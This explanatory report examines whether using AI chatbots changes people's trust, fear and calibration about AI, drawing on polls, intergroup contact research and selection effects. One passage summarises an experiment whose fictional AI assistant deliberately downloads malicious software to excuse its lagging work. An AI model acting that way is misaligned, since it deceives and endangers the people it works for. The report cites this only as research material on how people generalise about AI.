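# Does using AI change how people judge its risks and trustworthiness?

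## What it means to trust an AI system, fear it, or judge it accurately

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and write text on request. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used one in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. People who use AI trust it far more than people who do not. In November 2025 the survey organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults about AI. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used AI. Daily users were also less fearful about AI's effects. Among them, 31% expected AI to make American society worse over the next twenty years, compared with 65% of people who never used it.

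Whether using AI causes these differences is disputed, and there are four competing answers. The first is that use may reassure people, lowering fear and building trust, much as contact between groups of people can reduce prejudice. The second is that use may calibrate trust by teaching people what a system can and cannot do, so that trust rises in those who began too suspicious and falls in those who began too trusting.

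Use may also make people complacent, meaning that they check a system less than the frequency and seriousness of its errors warrant. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. Or use may change little beyond people's opinion of the tool itself, so that a person comes to like one chatbot but keeps the same opinion of AI in general and of the laws it needs. Young Americans roughly fit this pattern. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%).

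### Use, trust and trustworthiness

Hands-on use is a person's own interaction with an AI system, as opposed to reading or hearing about AI. This definition is hard to apply when people don't know they are using AI. Nine in ten people surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues used social media, but nearly half of the whole sample did not know that social media relies on AI. Someone who doesn't know this can hardly learn about AI from scrolling through a feed, which is a good reason to ask about chatbots or tools that people use intentionally. Chatbot users also vary widely in how often they use chatbots. Among users in the Pew Research Center survey, 8% used one almost constantly and 31% less often than several times a week.

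Trust in an AI system is the willingness to rely on it when a mistake could have harmful consequences. This definition draws on research on trust between people, particularly Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another's actions. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, instead treats trust as an attitude, separate from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can therefore differ, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot but has no time to engage it, or an office worker distrusts a chatbot but uses it to meet a deadline.

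People often use AI systems they distrust. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, sorted 123 American adults into three groups by their answers about chatbots. In the most distrustful group, called Hesitant Skeptics, 41% still used chatbots more than once a week. How often people use a system is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

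People's answers about trust depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the adults in the NORC survey had "some" or "a lot" of trust in AI's information. Four months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, found that only 21% thought they could trust such information most or almost all of the time, while 49% chose "only some of the time". Much the same kinds of people probably counted as trusting in one survey and wary in the other, since trust is unlikely to have collapsed over one winter. Levels of trust can therefore be compared only when surveys ask the same question.

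Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, which opinion polls can't measure. When Gillespie and colleagues report that 58% of people view AI systems as trustworthy, the figure describes *perceived* trustworthiness. It averages the 65% who had faith in AI's technical ability and the 52% who had faith in its safety and ethical soundness. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) stresses the distinction between actual and perceived trustworthiness because people can overestimate or underestimate how trustworthy a system is.

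Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite error, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

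A person can have the right amount of trust in an AI system for a bad reason, such as trusting a reliable chatbot because it sounds confident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) would not count this as warranted trust, a term it reserves for trust that the system's trustworthiness causes. The distinction matters because someone who trusts the chatbot for its tone will keep trusting it after its answers get worse.

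### Fear for oneself, fear for society, and the law

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person thinks the harms of AI are. It differs depending on whether people are asked about society or themselves. Pew Research Center asked the same people to predict AI's impact on both over the next twenty years. More expected a negative impact on society (40%) than on themselves (31%), and fewer expected a positive one (16% versus 23%). The gap is wider for jobs. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

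Some studies of perceived risk exclude society-wide harms. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked how likely a chatbot was to produce stereotypes, false information or offensive language, but left out economic and environmental harms because a user cannot observe them in a conversation. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but it means that a finding that users perceive less risk may concern offensive language in one study and mass unemployment in another.

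Support for regulation is another separate attitude. It means wanting the law to constrain how companies and others build and use AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the 47-country survey, reports that 70% of people worldwide believe regulation is necessary. Wanting regulation is different from expecting the government to do it well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

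A person can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what AI will do to society. In the NORC figures, 73% of people who used AI weekly had some or a lot of trust in its information, and 47% thought it would make society worse. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of weekly users must hold both views. Among occasional users, the shares were 56% and 63%, so at least 19% must hold both. In the worldwide survey, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 79% were concerned about negative outcomes, so at least a quarter were both willing to trust AI and concerned about it.

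Tolsdorf and colleagues found a version of this pattern even for risks within the conversation. The 42 people they called Cautious Trusters rated chatbots about as reliable as the most enthusiastic group did (3.23 versus 3.19 on a five-point scale), but thought false or unhelpful output was more likely (2.76 versus 2.16).

Trust and fear are still related. In the NORC survey, most people who trusted AI's information expected AI to improve society, compared with only 5% of those who didn't trust it at all. But a person can trust AI and fear it without contradiction. A translator who finds that a chatbot translates well gains a reason both to rely on it and to worry about her income.

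### Two measures of calibration

Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it is. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes calibrated trust as confidence that tracks a system's capabilities and limitations. To measure it, a researcher needs a set of questions with known answers. The system answers them, and a person estimates for each answer the probability that it is right. Two numbers then summarise the person's judgement:

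- Bias = the average probability the person gives − the share of answers that are right.
- Discrimination = the average probability given to right answers − the average probability given to wrong answers.

A person with a positive bias expects too much of the system, and a person with a negative bias expects too little. For example, two people might spend a month using a system that is right 75% of the time. An enthusiast expects it to be right 90% of the time at first and 80% by the end. A sceptic's estimate rises from 50% to 70%.

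| | Expects before | Expects after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 80% | +15 points | +5 points |
| Sceptic | 50% | 70% | −25 points | −5 points |

The enthusiast's trust fell and the sceptic's rose, and both became better calibrated, so a change in trust alone does not show whether judgement improved. A survey that averaged their expectations would show even less. It would record a modest rise in trust, from 70% to 75%, but miss that one of them had lost confidence and that the typical error had shrunk from 20 points to 5.

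Discrimination measures how well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones, which bias does not. Suppose a user gives every answer from this system a 75% probability of being right. Her bias and discrimination are both zero. Out of 100 answers 25 are wrong, but she can't tell which, so if she has time to check 25 answers she will catch about six errors. Another user gives right answers 85% on average and wrong answers 45%. His average is also 75%, so his bias is zero too, but his discrimination is 40 points. If he starts by checking the answers he doubts most, he should catch many more errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for the confidence that AI models attach to their own answers. In one of its scenarios, a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal had to discard over half of its correct answers to cut its error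 rate from 25% to 5%.

People are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, at least when the subject is unfamiliar. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed participants questions with answers and explanations from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o), and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored about 75% to 78%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

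Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with a different formula from the simple bias above. They grouped estimates into bands, took the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. For example, someone who expects 95% accuracy on legal questions and 55% on arithmetic, from a system that scores 75% on both, has no overall bias but is off by 20 points on each. However, the result does not show whether a person trusts the system too much or too little, which is essential to the dispute between reassurance and calibration.

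*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) includes in its definition of calibrated trust a process in which repeated interaction corrects trust that is too high or too low. A person can also have the right level of trust from the start, through luck or good information, so researchers have to observe the correction before they can attribute the improvement to use. Both measures also require known correct answers. These exist for trivia questions but not yet for the effect of AI on society over the next twenty years, so nobody can compute the bias of a person's fears about it.

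### Surveys, panels and experiments

The NORC figures on trust come from a cross-sectional survey, which questions a sample of people at one time, and they compare people who use AI with people who do not. NORC takes the figures as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other. That may well be right, but the same figures would appear if trusting people took up AI and distrustful people stayed away. Researchers call this selection, meaning that a difference that existed before use helped determine who became a user. Some selection surely occurs, since 45% of the non-users in the Pew Research Center survey named distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them.

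A panel study puts the same questions to the same people at two or more times and so measures within-person change. If a woman's trust rises after she takes up a chatbot, her schooling or her lifelong optimism cannot easily explain the rise, because she had both before. A new job or a run of favourable news in the same months still could. (Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of respondents. Pew's American Trends Panel is such a pool, but the Pew figures above that set one group against another compare different people at one time.)

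In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns people at random to use the system or not. With enough participants, this makes the two groups alike in everything else, so a later difference in trust that is too large to be due to chance must come from that assignment. Experiments give the best evidence of cause, but they are usually short, and people may learn something different from an hour with a chatbot in a study than from a year of using it at work.

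Studies measure trust on different scales, such as five-point or hundred-point ones, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of answers from the average. In the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, trust in the reliability of chatbots averaged 2.92 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.78. An experience that raised the average by 0.16 would have an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who had that experience would report more trust than about 58% of people who did not, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The most and least trusting of the survey's three groups differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large gap, but the researchers had formed the groups partly from these same answers.

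## How contact between groups of people changes prejudice

The idea that using AI reassures people resembles an older idea in social psychology, that meeting members of a group they dislike or fear leads people to think better of that group. Researchers have studied this since the 1940s. They call such meetings intergroup contact and the other group the outgroup. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, a textbook chapter by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, defines prejudice as a negative attitude towards a group and its members, which often comes from stereotypes rather than experience. Research on contact faces two difficulties that also arise with AI. Tolerant people may seek out contact, as trusting people may seek out chatbots, and someone who comes to like one member of a group may not change their opinion of the rest.

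### Allport's hypothesis

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the 1940s, when the sociologist Norman Brophy interviewed white sailors in the newly desegregated United States Merchant Marine. As Müller and colleagues recount, sailors who had never shipped with a Black crewmate scored highest on his index of prejudice, and those who had made four or more voyages with Black crewmates scored lowest. That fits the idea that contact reduces prejudice, but sailors who were already prejudiced could also have avoided mixed crews.

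A study of public housing dealt with this problem better. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes how Deutsch and Collins compared two housing projects in Newark with two in New York City. The Newark projects put Black and white residents in separate buildings, while the New York projects assigned apartments without regard to race or personal preference. White women in the New York projects had more contact with their Black neighbours than those in Newark, thought more highly of them and were more supportive of interracial housing. The women had not chosen their neighbours, so their earlier tolerance could not easily explain who lived next to whom, though the two cities may have differed in other ways.

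The psychologist Gordon Allport turned such findings into a hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He held that contact reduces prejudice under four conditions:

- Equal status: neither group ranks above the other within the situation.
- Common goals: both groups want the same outcome.
- Cooperation: they have to work together to get it.
- Support from authorities, law or custom: an employer, school or community approves of the contact.

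A mixed football team with the town's backing meets all four of Allport's conditions. A white employer who knows Black people only as his servants may have years of daily contact with them that meets almost none of the conditions and simply confirms the racial ranking he already believes in. Allport expected casual contact to do harm, and *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) quotes his warning that "the more contact the more trouble".

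Allport wrote that equal-status contact in pursuit of common goals may reduce prejudice, and that institutional support greatly enhances the effect. Later writers often make the stronger claim that all four conditions are necessary. Whether they are necessary or only helpful matters for AI, because a person's dealings with a chatbot do not meet all of them.

### Anxiety, empathy and knowledge

Early theorists thought contact reduced prejudice because people learned about the other group, discovered how similar they were and dropped their false beliefs. American campaigners of the mid-twentieth century held "Brotherhood Dinners" each February on this principle. Later researchers proposed two explanations based more on emotion. Contact might reduce anxiety, because a person who dreads an encounter finds that it goes well, or increase empathy, because a person who makes a friend in the other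 group starts to see things from the friend's side.

Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared the three routes by pooling 54 studies that had measured at least one of them. For each route, they estimated the relationship between contact and the intermediate step, such as anxiety, and the relationship between that step and prejudice among people with the same amount of contact. Both estimates are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Multiplying them gives the part of the relationship between contact and prejudice that passes through the step. For anxiety, this is 0.29 × 0.31, or about 0.09, out of a total of 0.29.

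| Intermediate step | Link from contact to the step | Link from the step to prejudice | Share of the total relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.29 | +0.31 | 31% |
| Empathy | +0.35 | −0.32 | 30% |
| Knowledge | +0.22 | −0.08 | 6% |

People who had more contact with the other group knew more about it, but those who knew more were only slightly less prejudiced. In the few samples that measured both anxiety and empathy, the two together accounted for roughly half of the relationship between contact and prejudice.

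These figures do not show that anxiety or empathy causes the change. Most of the underlying studies measured everything by questionnaire, and people may feel relaxed around the other group because they already have little prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp say they cannot infer causes directly from the results. They suggest that anxiety may have to fall before empathy and knowledge can have much effect. This is plausible, but testing it would take experiments that follow people over time.

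### How large the effect is

Three reviews have pooled the research on contact. Each used stricter rules than the one before, and the strictest found by far the smallest effect. The right-hand column of the table shows the percentage of people without contact who would be more prejudiced than the average person with contact, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. A value of 50% means no effect.

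| Review | Studies | Design | Average effect in standard deviations | More prejudiced than the average person with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 | 5% randomised experiments | about 0.43 | 67% |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 | all randomised, delayed outcomes | 0.39 | 65% |
| Lowe | 41 | all randomised and preregistered | 0.08 to 0.13 | 53% to 55% |

Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 review covered about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of its samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. Surveys and field studies made up 71% of the research, so the result could reflect tolerant people choosing to have more contact. In that case the relationship should be strongest where people could choose, but it was strongest where they had no choice (a correlation of −0.28, against −0.22 with full choice). That counts against selection as the whole explanation, although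 the difference vanished once Pettigrew and Tropp controlled for the quality of the studies.

The results were mixed on publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. Unpublished studies in the collection showed effects at least as large as published ones, which suggests little bias. But one statistical test indicated that many small studies with weak results were missing, and after correcting for them there was no significant overall relationship. A relationship remained among the studies with strong comparison groups.

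Paluck, Green and Green included only studies that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day after the contact began. Only eight studies in the 2006 collection met both conditions, and newer research brought the total to 27. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. Because the studies assigned contact at random, this reduction cannot be due to less prejudiced people choosing to have more contact.

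Publication bias might have inflated the measured effect of contact on prejudice. The larger studies found smaller effects, which is the pattern this bias produces. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so when researchers leave nonsignificant results unpublished, the small studies that are published overstate the effect. Three of the 27 studies had a pre-analysis plan, a public commitment to particular measures and methods before the work began. Their average effect was 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the others. That difference is large, but three studies are too few to settle the matter.

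The effect of contact also varied widely by type of prejudice. It was largest for attitudes to people with disabilities, and without those studies the average effect fell to 0.20. No randomised study of racial or ethnic prejudice had included anyone over 25.

The economist Matt Lowe designed his review, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), to avoid publication bias. He searched 2,483 entries in public registries, where researchers post their plans in advance, and found 53 suitable experiments. He obtained results for 41 of them, published or not. Those 41 experiments had 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand as primary, so nobody could choose which outcomes to emphasize after seeing the results.

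The average effect of contact alone was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving the less prejudiced answer to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13. Larger experiments did not find smaller effects this time, which suggests that the method worked. Effects varied from place to place, and Lowe estimates that roughly a quarter of future programmes would leave prejudice unchanged or make it worse.

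Part of the decline from 0.39 to about 0.1 comes from how reviewers pick numbers out of papers. Paluck, Green and Green took the outcome emphasized in each paper, while Lowe averaged every primary outcome. When he applied his rules to 13 studies that another reviewer had also covered, he got 0.04 where the other reviewer had got 0.12. His figure is the better guide to what an arranged programme will achieve, but it is less informative about long friendships, because the median experiment involved one hour of contact and half of the experiments introduced participants to only one member of the other group. Yet more contact did not reliably help. In Hungarian schools, random seating gave pupils several hundred hours beside a classmate of another ethnicity, and the researchers detected no effect on discrimination or friendship.

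Among the face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions, Lowe found an average effect slightly smaller than in the full set, and about 0.05 when the contact was also long. This comparison is weak evidence, because experiments in places as different as an Indian factory and a Norwegian army camp differ in much more than whether they meet the conditions. Experiments that deliberately varied a condition have mostly found that it helps. In one of Lowe's own experiments, Indian men who played cricket on the same team as men of other castes treated them better afterwards, while playing against them seemed, if anything, to do harm. In Mexico, researchers paired people with supporters of a rival party for a ten-minute task. Tolerant behaviour rose straight away whether or not the two had equal status, but the increase lasted only in the equal pairs. The conditions therefore seem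 to make contact more effective, but meeting them does not guarantee a large effect.

### From one person to the whole group

Someone who befriends a Muslim teammate may or may not come to think better of Muslims in general. Psychologists call the spread of an attitude from one person to their group generalisation, and without it contact would do little to reduce prejudice across society. Pettigrew and Tropp were optimistic that attitudes do spread this way. In their 2006 data, contact was related almost as strongly to attitudes towards the whole outgroup (−0.21) as to attitudes towards the people met (−0.23).

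Lowe compared the effects of contact on attitudes and behaviour towards the outgroup in general with its effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. He compared them within the same experiments, so the contact was identical. The effects on the outgroup in general were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller. Few experiments had measured both kinds of outcome, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is at least as large as the average effect of contact itself.

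In an experiment in northern Iraq after the Islamic State's defeat, the political scientist Salma Mousa organised a football league for Christian men who had returned to their home town. She randomly chose some teams to receive Muslim players and kept the others all-Christian. Müller and colleagues report that some Christians objected at first, but that by midseason players on mixed teams were pooling money for their Muslim teammates' taxi fares. Six months after the league ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from all-Christian teams. They were no more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event. Mousa described trusting Muslim strangers as "too much of an ask".

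The Norwegian army randomly assigned conscripts to shared rooms for eight weeks of training. Those who shared with ethnic minority soldiers came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, so their improved opinion extended beyond their roommates. But they were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

Researchers are still unsure why generalisation so often fails. A person may treat a likeable member of a disliked group as an exception, which leaves the stereotype intact. This is harder to do after meeting many members. In an experiment in India, Lowe and colleagues had Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created stronger ties, but only the Hindus who worked with several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Even they did not behave differently towards Muslims as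 a group.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people should keep each other's group in mind when they meet. *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact* (Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rival theories. According to one, people should meet as individuals, because thinking in categories promotes prejudice. According to another, they should stay aware of each other's group, because otherwise they have no reason to connect a pleasant encounter with that group. A compromise is to give people a shared identity, such as membership of one team, while they keep their separate group identities.

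Limited generalisation may also be reasonable, because a teammate is only one member of a group of millions. Lowe points out that researchers have not yet worked out how much a perfectly rational person would generalise from such a meeting, so they cannot tell whether people generalise too little or about the right amount.

### What may carry over to AI

The analogy with AI assumes that people place machines in social categories, much as they do strangers. Smith, Šabanović and Fraune (2021) argue in *Human–robot interaction through the lens of social psychological theories of intergroup behavior* that people treat robots much like other humans but, because robots are different, regard them as members of an outgroup that may compete with their own. Kanero has adapted a contact procedure for conversations between people and a robot. Chatbots have no bodies, but they converse, and people who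 fear for their jobs may well see AI as a competitor.

The theory's claim that contact reduces anxiety is the part most likely to apply to AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may expect to feel foolish, be deceived or lose control of private information. An uneventful hour of asking about recipes could relieve some of that anxiety, as an uneventful conversation does with a stranger. But this would only make the person less nervous about using the chatbot, and they could still have as much reason as before to fear that it will eliminate their job.

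Empathy applies less well to AI. Between people, it reduces prejudice by showing a person what life is like for someone whose interests they had ignored. Users may feel sympathy for a chatbot, but that gives them no reason to think its answers are accurate or its effects on society are benign. Knowledge explains the least of contact's effect on prejudice between human groups, but it could matter more with AI, because users can see directly whether the system does what they need. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about her home town can judge its accuracy from what she already knows.

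Evidence also suggests that people readily generalise from one AI to the whole category, at least when that AI behaves badly. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) asked 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version the assistant followed standard procedure. In the other it deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. Readers of the second version expected worse behaviour from other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

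The difference appeared in a second experiment with 684 people, in which the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions concerned all AIs or all humans. Ezal's misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, and so treat one AI's behavior as evidence about the rest. The result shows that people can generalize from one AI to AIs as a group, but not that they generalize as much from good experiences as from bad ones. The participants also read a story about an assistant rather than using one.

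Evidence from online contact also favours the analogy. The seven online experiments in Lowe's review had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the face-to-face ones, and in six of the online experiments people communicated only by text, as most chatbot users do. Lowe suggests that meeting online may cause less anxiety, which would apply to chatbots too. But the larger effects may have little to do with text. Lowe also suggests that online participants may be more willing to give the answers they think the researcher wants, and six of the seven online experiments paired people with supporters of a rival political party.

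### Where the analogy breaks down

Contact researchers presume that prejudice is a mistake. Lowe records every result so that a positive number means less prejudice, and nobody objects, because a Muslim footballer has done nothing to deserve the suspicion he meets. The same can't be presumed of fear of AI. Suppose a lawyer worries that chatbots invent court cases, then uses one for a month on questions it happens to answer well and stops worrying. Contact researchers would score this change as an improvement, but if the chatbot invents cases often enough to matter, she has lost a belief that protected her clients.

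Many fears of AI, like prejudices, may come from stereotypes, in this case taken from films or headlines, and experience could improve on these. But someone who fears AI because of a film may still have the level of risk roughly right. Using AI could then make her feel better informed while moving her further from the truth, and a study that measured only her fear would not detect the error.

AI products also differ from strangers because companies build them to please. Developers adjust chatbots partly based on which answers people rate highly, and they profit when users return. Contact programmes are somewhat artificial too, since organisers generally want participants to get along, and Mousa recruited Muslim players of similar ability to the Christians. But a friendly Muslim teammate is evidence against a man's belief that Muslims are hostile, whereas a chatbot's friendliness is hardly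 evidence about whether its medical advice is sound or whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

Users and chatbots also lack equal status, which is central to Allport's hypothesis, because the user gives the instructions and can reject answers or end the conversation at will. Allport's other conditions are loosely met: the chatbot works towards the user's goal, which resembles cooperation, and support from authorities varies, since an employer or school may encourage or forbid chatbot use.

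Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact went with less prejudice even without Allport's conditions, so people could warm to AI without having equal status with it. The Mexican experiment suggests that the warmth would fade sooner without equal status, though ten minutes with a political opponent is very different from a year with a chatbot. Being in command could also have an effect that contact between equals does not. A person who finds a chatbot obedient may conclude that people have AI under control. That conclusion would rest on experience with a consumer product and might not hold for a system that acts with less supervision.

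The experience that contact theory values can also go out of date with AI, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping its name and appearance. What someone learns about a teammate in March, by contrast, is mostly still true in September. A user who learned last year that a chatbot was bad at arithmetic may now be checking sums that it gets right. Another who learned that it summarised documents faithfully may be relying on a version that omits more.

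AI is a much more varied category than most human groups. It includes chatbots, systems that screen job applicants and weapons that select targets. A good experience with a chatbot supports some conclusions about similar chatbots but very few about weapons. Researchers who study prejudice are disappointed when good contact with one member of a group does little to change people's views of the whole group, but people may be showing good judgement when they don't extend their view of one AI system to AI in general.

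### What contact theory predicts about AI

If AI works like an outgroup, using it should improve attitudes slightly on average. The best estimate for the effect of contact between people is around 0.1 standard deviations, and an estimate based on the online experiments would be nearer 0.3. Both are much smaller than the gap in trust between daily users and people who had never used AI in the NORC survey, which is about 1.7 standard deviations if trust follows a bell curve. Even the 0.39 that Paluck, Green and Green found would account for less than a quarter of that gap. Daily users have had far more exposure than people in a one-hour experiment, but longer contact did not produce larger effects in Lowe's data. The rest of the gap would then have to come from something else, most likely selection.

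The theory also predicts that opinions of the chatbot used should improve more than opinions of AI in general. This fits an early test by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, which reports that using a chatbot shaped opinions of that chatbot but not of AI in general. Results from the Norwegian conscripts also suggest that users who come to think AI is competent remain just as doubtful about what it will do to their country. That would match the many people who trust AI's answers but expect it to harm society.

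Research on contact also predicts that people who try several AI systems should generalise more than people who spend the same time with one, as the Hindus who met several Muslims did. People who regard their chatbot as typical of AI should generalise more than those who see it as a useful exception. Bad experiences should also affect how people see AI, and Manoli and colleagues give a reason to think this effect would generalise easily to other systems.

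The theory doesn't cover whether the new attitude is more accurate than the old one. Its measures record how warmly people feel towards a group and how willing they are to deal with its members, but not whether they trust it the right amount. By these measures, contact would have failed for the enthusiast in the earlier example, whose trust became more accurate as it fell. The theory also doesn't address whether people who have grown comfortable with AI keep checking its work, because contact between people is meant to end suspicion, and some suspicion of a fallible machine is useful. Finally, a warmer attitude doesn't determine what laws someone will want, since a person can like a product and still want the government to regulate the company that makes it.

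## Why people who use AI think better of it than people who do not

Research on contact between people suggests that using AI should improve opinions of it slightly, but the gap in opinion between light and heavy users is very large. In Johns Hopkins University's Future Realities poll of April and May 2026, 80% of skilled daily users felt positive about AI, compared with 24% of people who had tried it a few times. A brief trial evidently doesn't win most people over. People's opinions of AI probably also affect how much they use it, because some who tried a chatbot and disliked it stopped, while those who liked it carried on and became skilled.

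### A large gap in trust and a small one in worry

Users and other people differ less when pollsters ask about worry. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026. In that survey, 68% of Americans who use AI daily were worried about it, compared with 74% of all Americans, according to the French technology site Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The difference was even smaller in an August 2026 survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, where 48% of daily users and half of all Americans were worried.

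The figures for all Americans include daily users, which makes the differences between daily users and everyone else look smaller than they are. If a quarter of Americans use AI every day, about the share Gottfried and colleagues found for chatbots, then about 76% of everyone else was worried in the Gallup survey and about 51% in the Rutgers survey. The gaps between daily users and everyone else are then 8 points and 3 points. But in the NORC survey, daily users and people who never used AI were 60 points apart on trust in AI's information and 34 points apart on whether AI would make society worse.

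A larger gap between users and non-users in trust than in worry can't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind, because contact theory and selection would both predict it. People mostly experience a chatbot through its answers, so contact would affect trust more than worry. But someone who already thinks the answers are worthless also has little reason to use a chatbot every day. Worry about unemployment is a much weaker reason to stay away, and a worried accountant may use AI more to keep up with her colleagues.

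### How selection can produce the gap by itself

Suppose 50 people like AI and 50 are wary of it. When a chatbot comes out, 80% of those who like AI and 20% of those who are wary start using it, and nobody's opinion ever changes.

| | Warm | Wary | Share who are warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Non-users | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A pollster who surveyed these 100 people would find a 60-point gap, as large as the gap in trust that NORC found, even though using the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

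Selection can also make opinion seem to change over time. Suppose that a year later 90% of the warm people and 50% of the wary people use the chatbot. There are now 45 warm users and 25 wary ones, so the warm share of users has fallen from 80% to 64%. Among non-users, 5 are warm and 25 are wary, so the warm share has fallen from 20% to 17%. Both groups look warier of AI than before, although none of the 100 people has changed their mind. A poll may therefore find that users have become warier of AI only because warier people have started using it.

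The example assumes that warm people are four times as likely as wary people to take up the chatbot. Real sorting may be weaker, but the reasons people give for avoiding chatbots suggest that it is still substantial. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American non-users about five possible reasons, six in ten named lack of interest as a major one. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Most non-users have therefore formed a view of chatbots and acted on it.

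These answers also count against one version of the contact hypothesis, which is that people avoid chatbots because they dread an awkward encounter, and that a pleasant first conversation might change their minds. Fewer than one in five non-users said that fear of judgement kept them away, and fewer than a third named not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason. A pleasant conversation would be less likely to change the mind of someone who stays away because they don't want a company to have their data.

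Not everyone who uses AI chose to, though. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them must do so because an employer expects it. These workers didn't choose to use AI, just as the white women in the New York housing projects didn't choose their neighbours. If they also came to think better of AI, selection would be a weaker explanation for users' more favourable views. But surveys comparing users with non-users rarely separate these workers from people who signed up out of enthusiasm.

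### Enthusiasts, experts and the example of nanotechnology

Groups that use chatbots heavily can be either optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Seven in ten Asian American adults use chatbots and roughly half do so daily, more than in any other racial or ethnic group that Pew Research Center reports on. They are also the only such group in which more people expect AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). The difference remains after accounting for gender, age, income and education. Adults under 30 are almost as likely as Asian Americans to use chatbots, but only 14% of them expect AI to have a positive impact on society. Any effect that using AI has on people's opinions is therefore not strong enough to override other differences between these groups.

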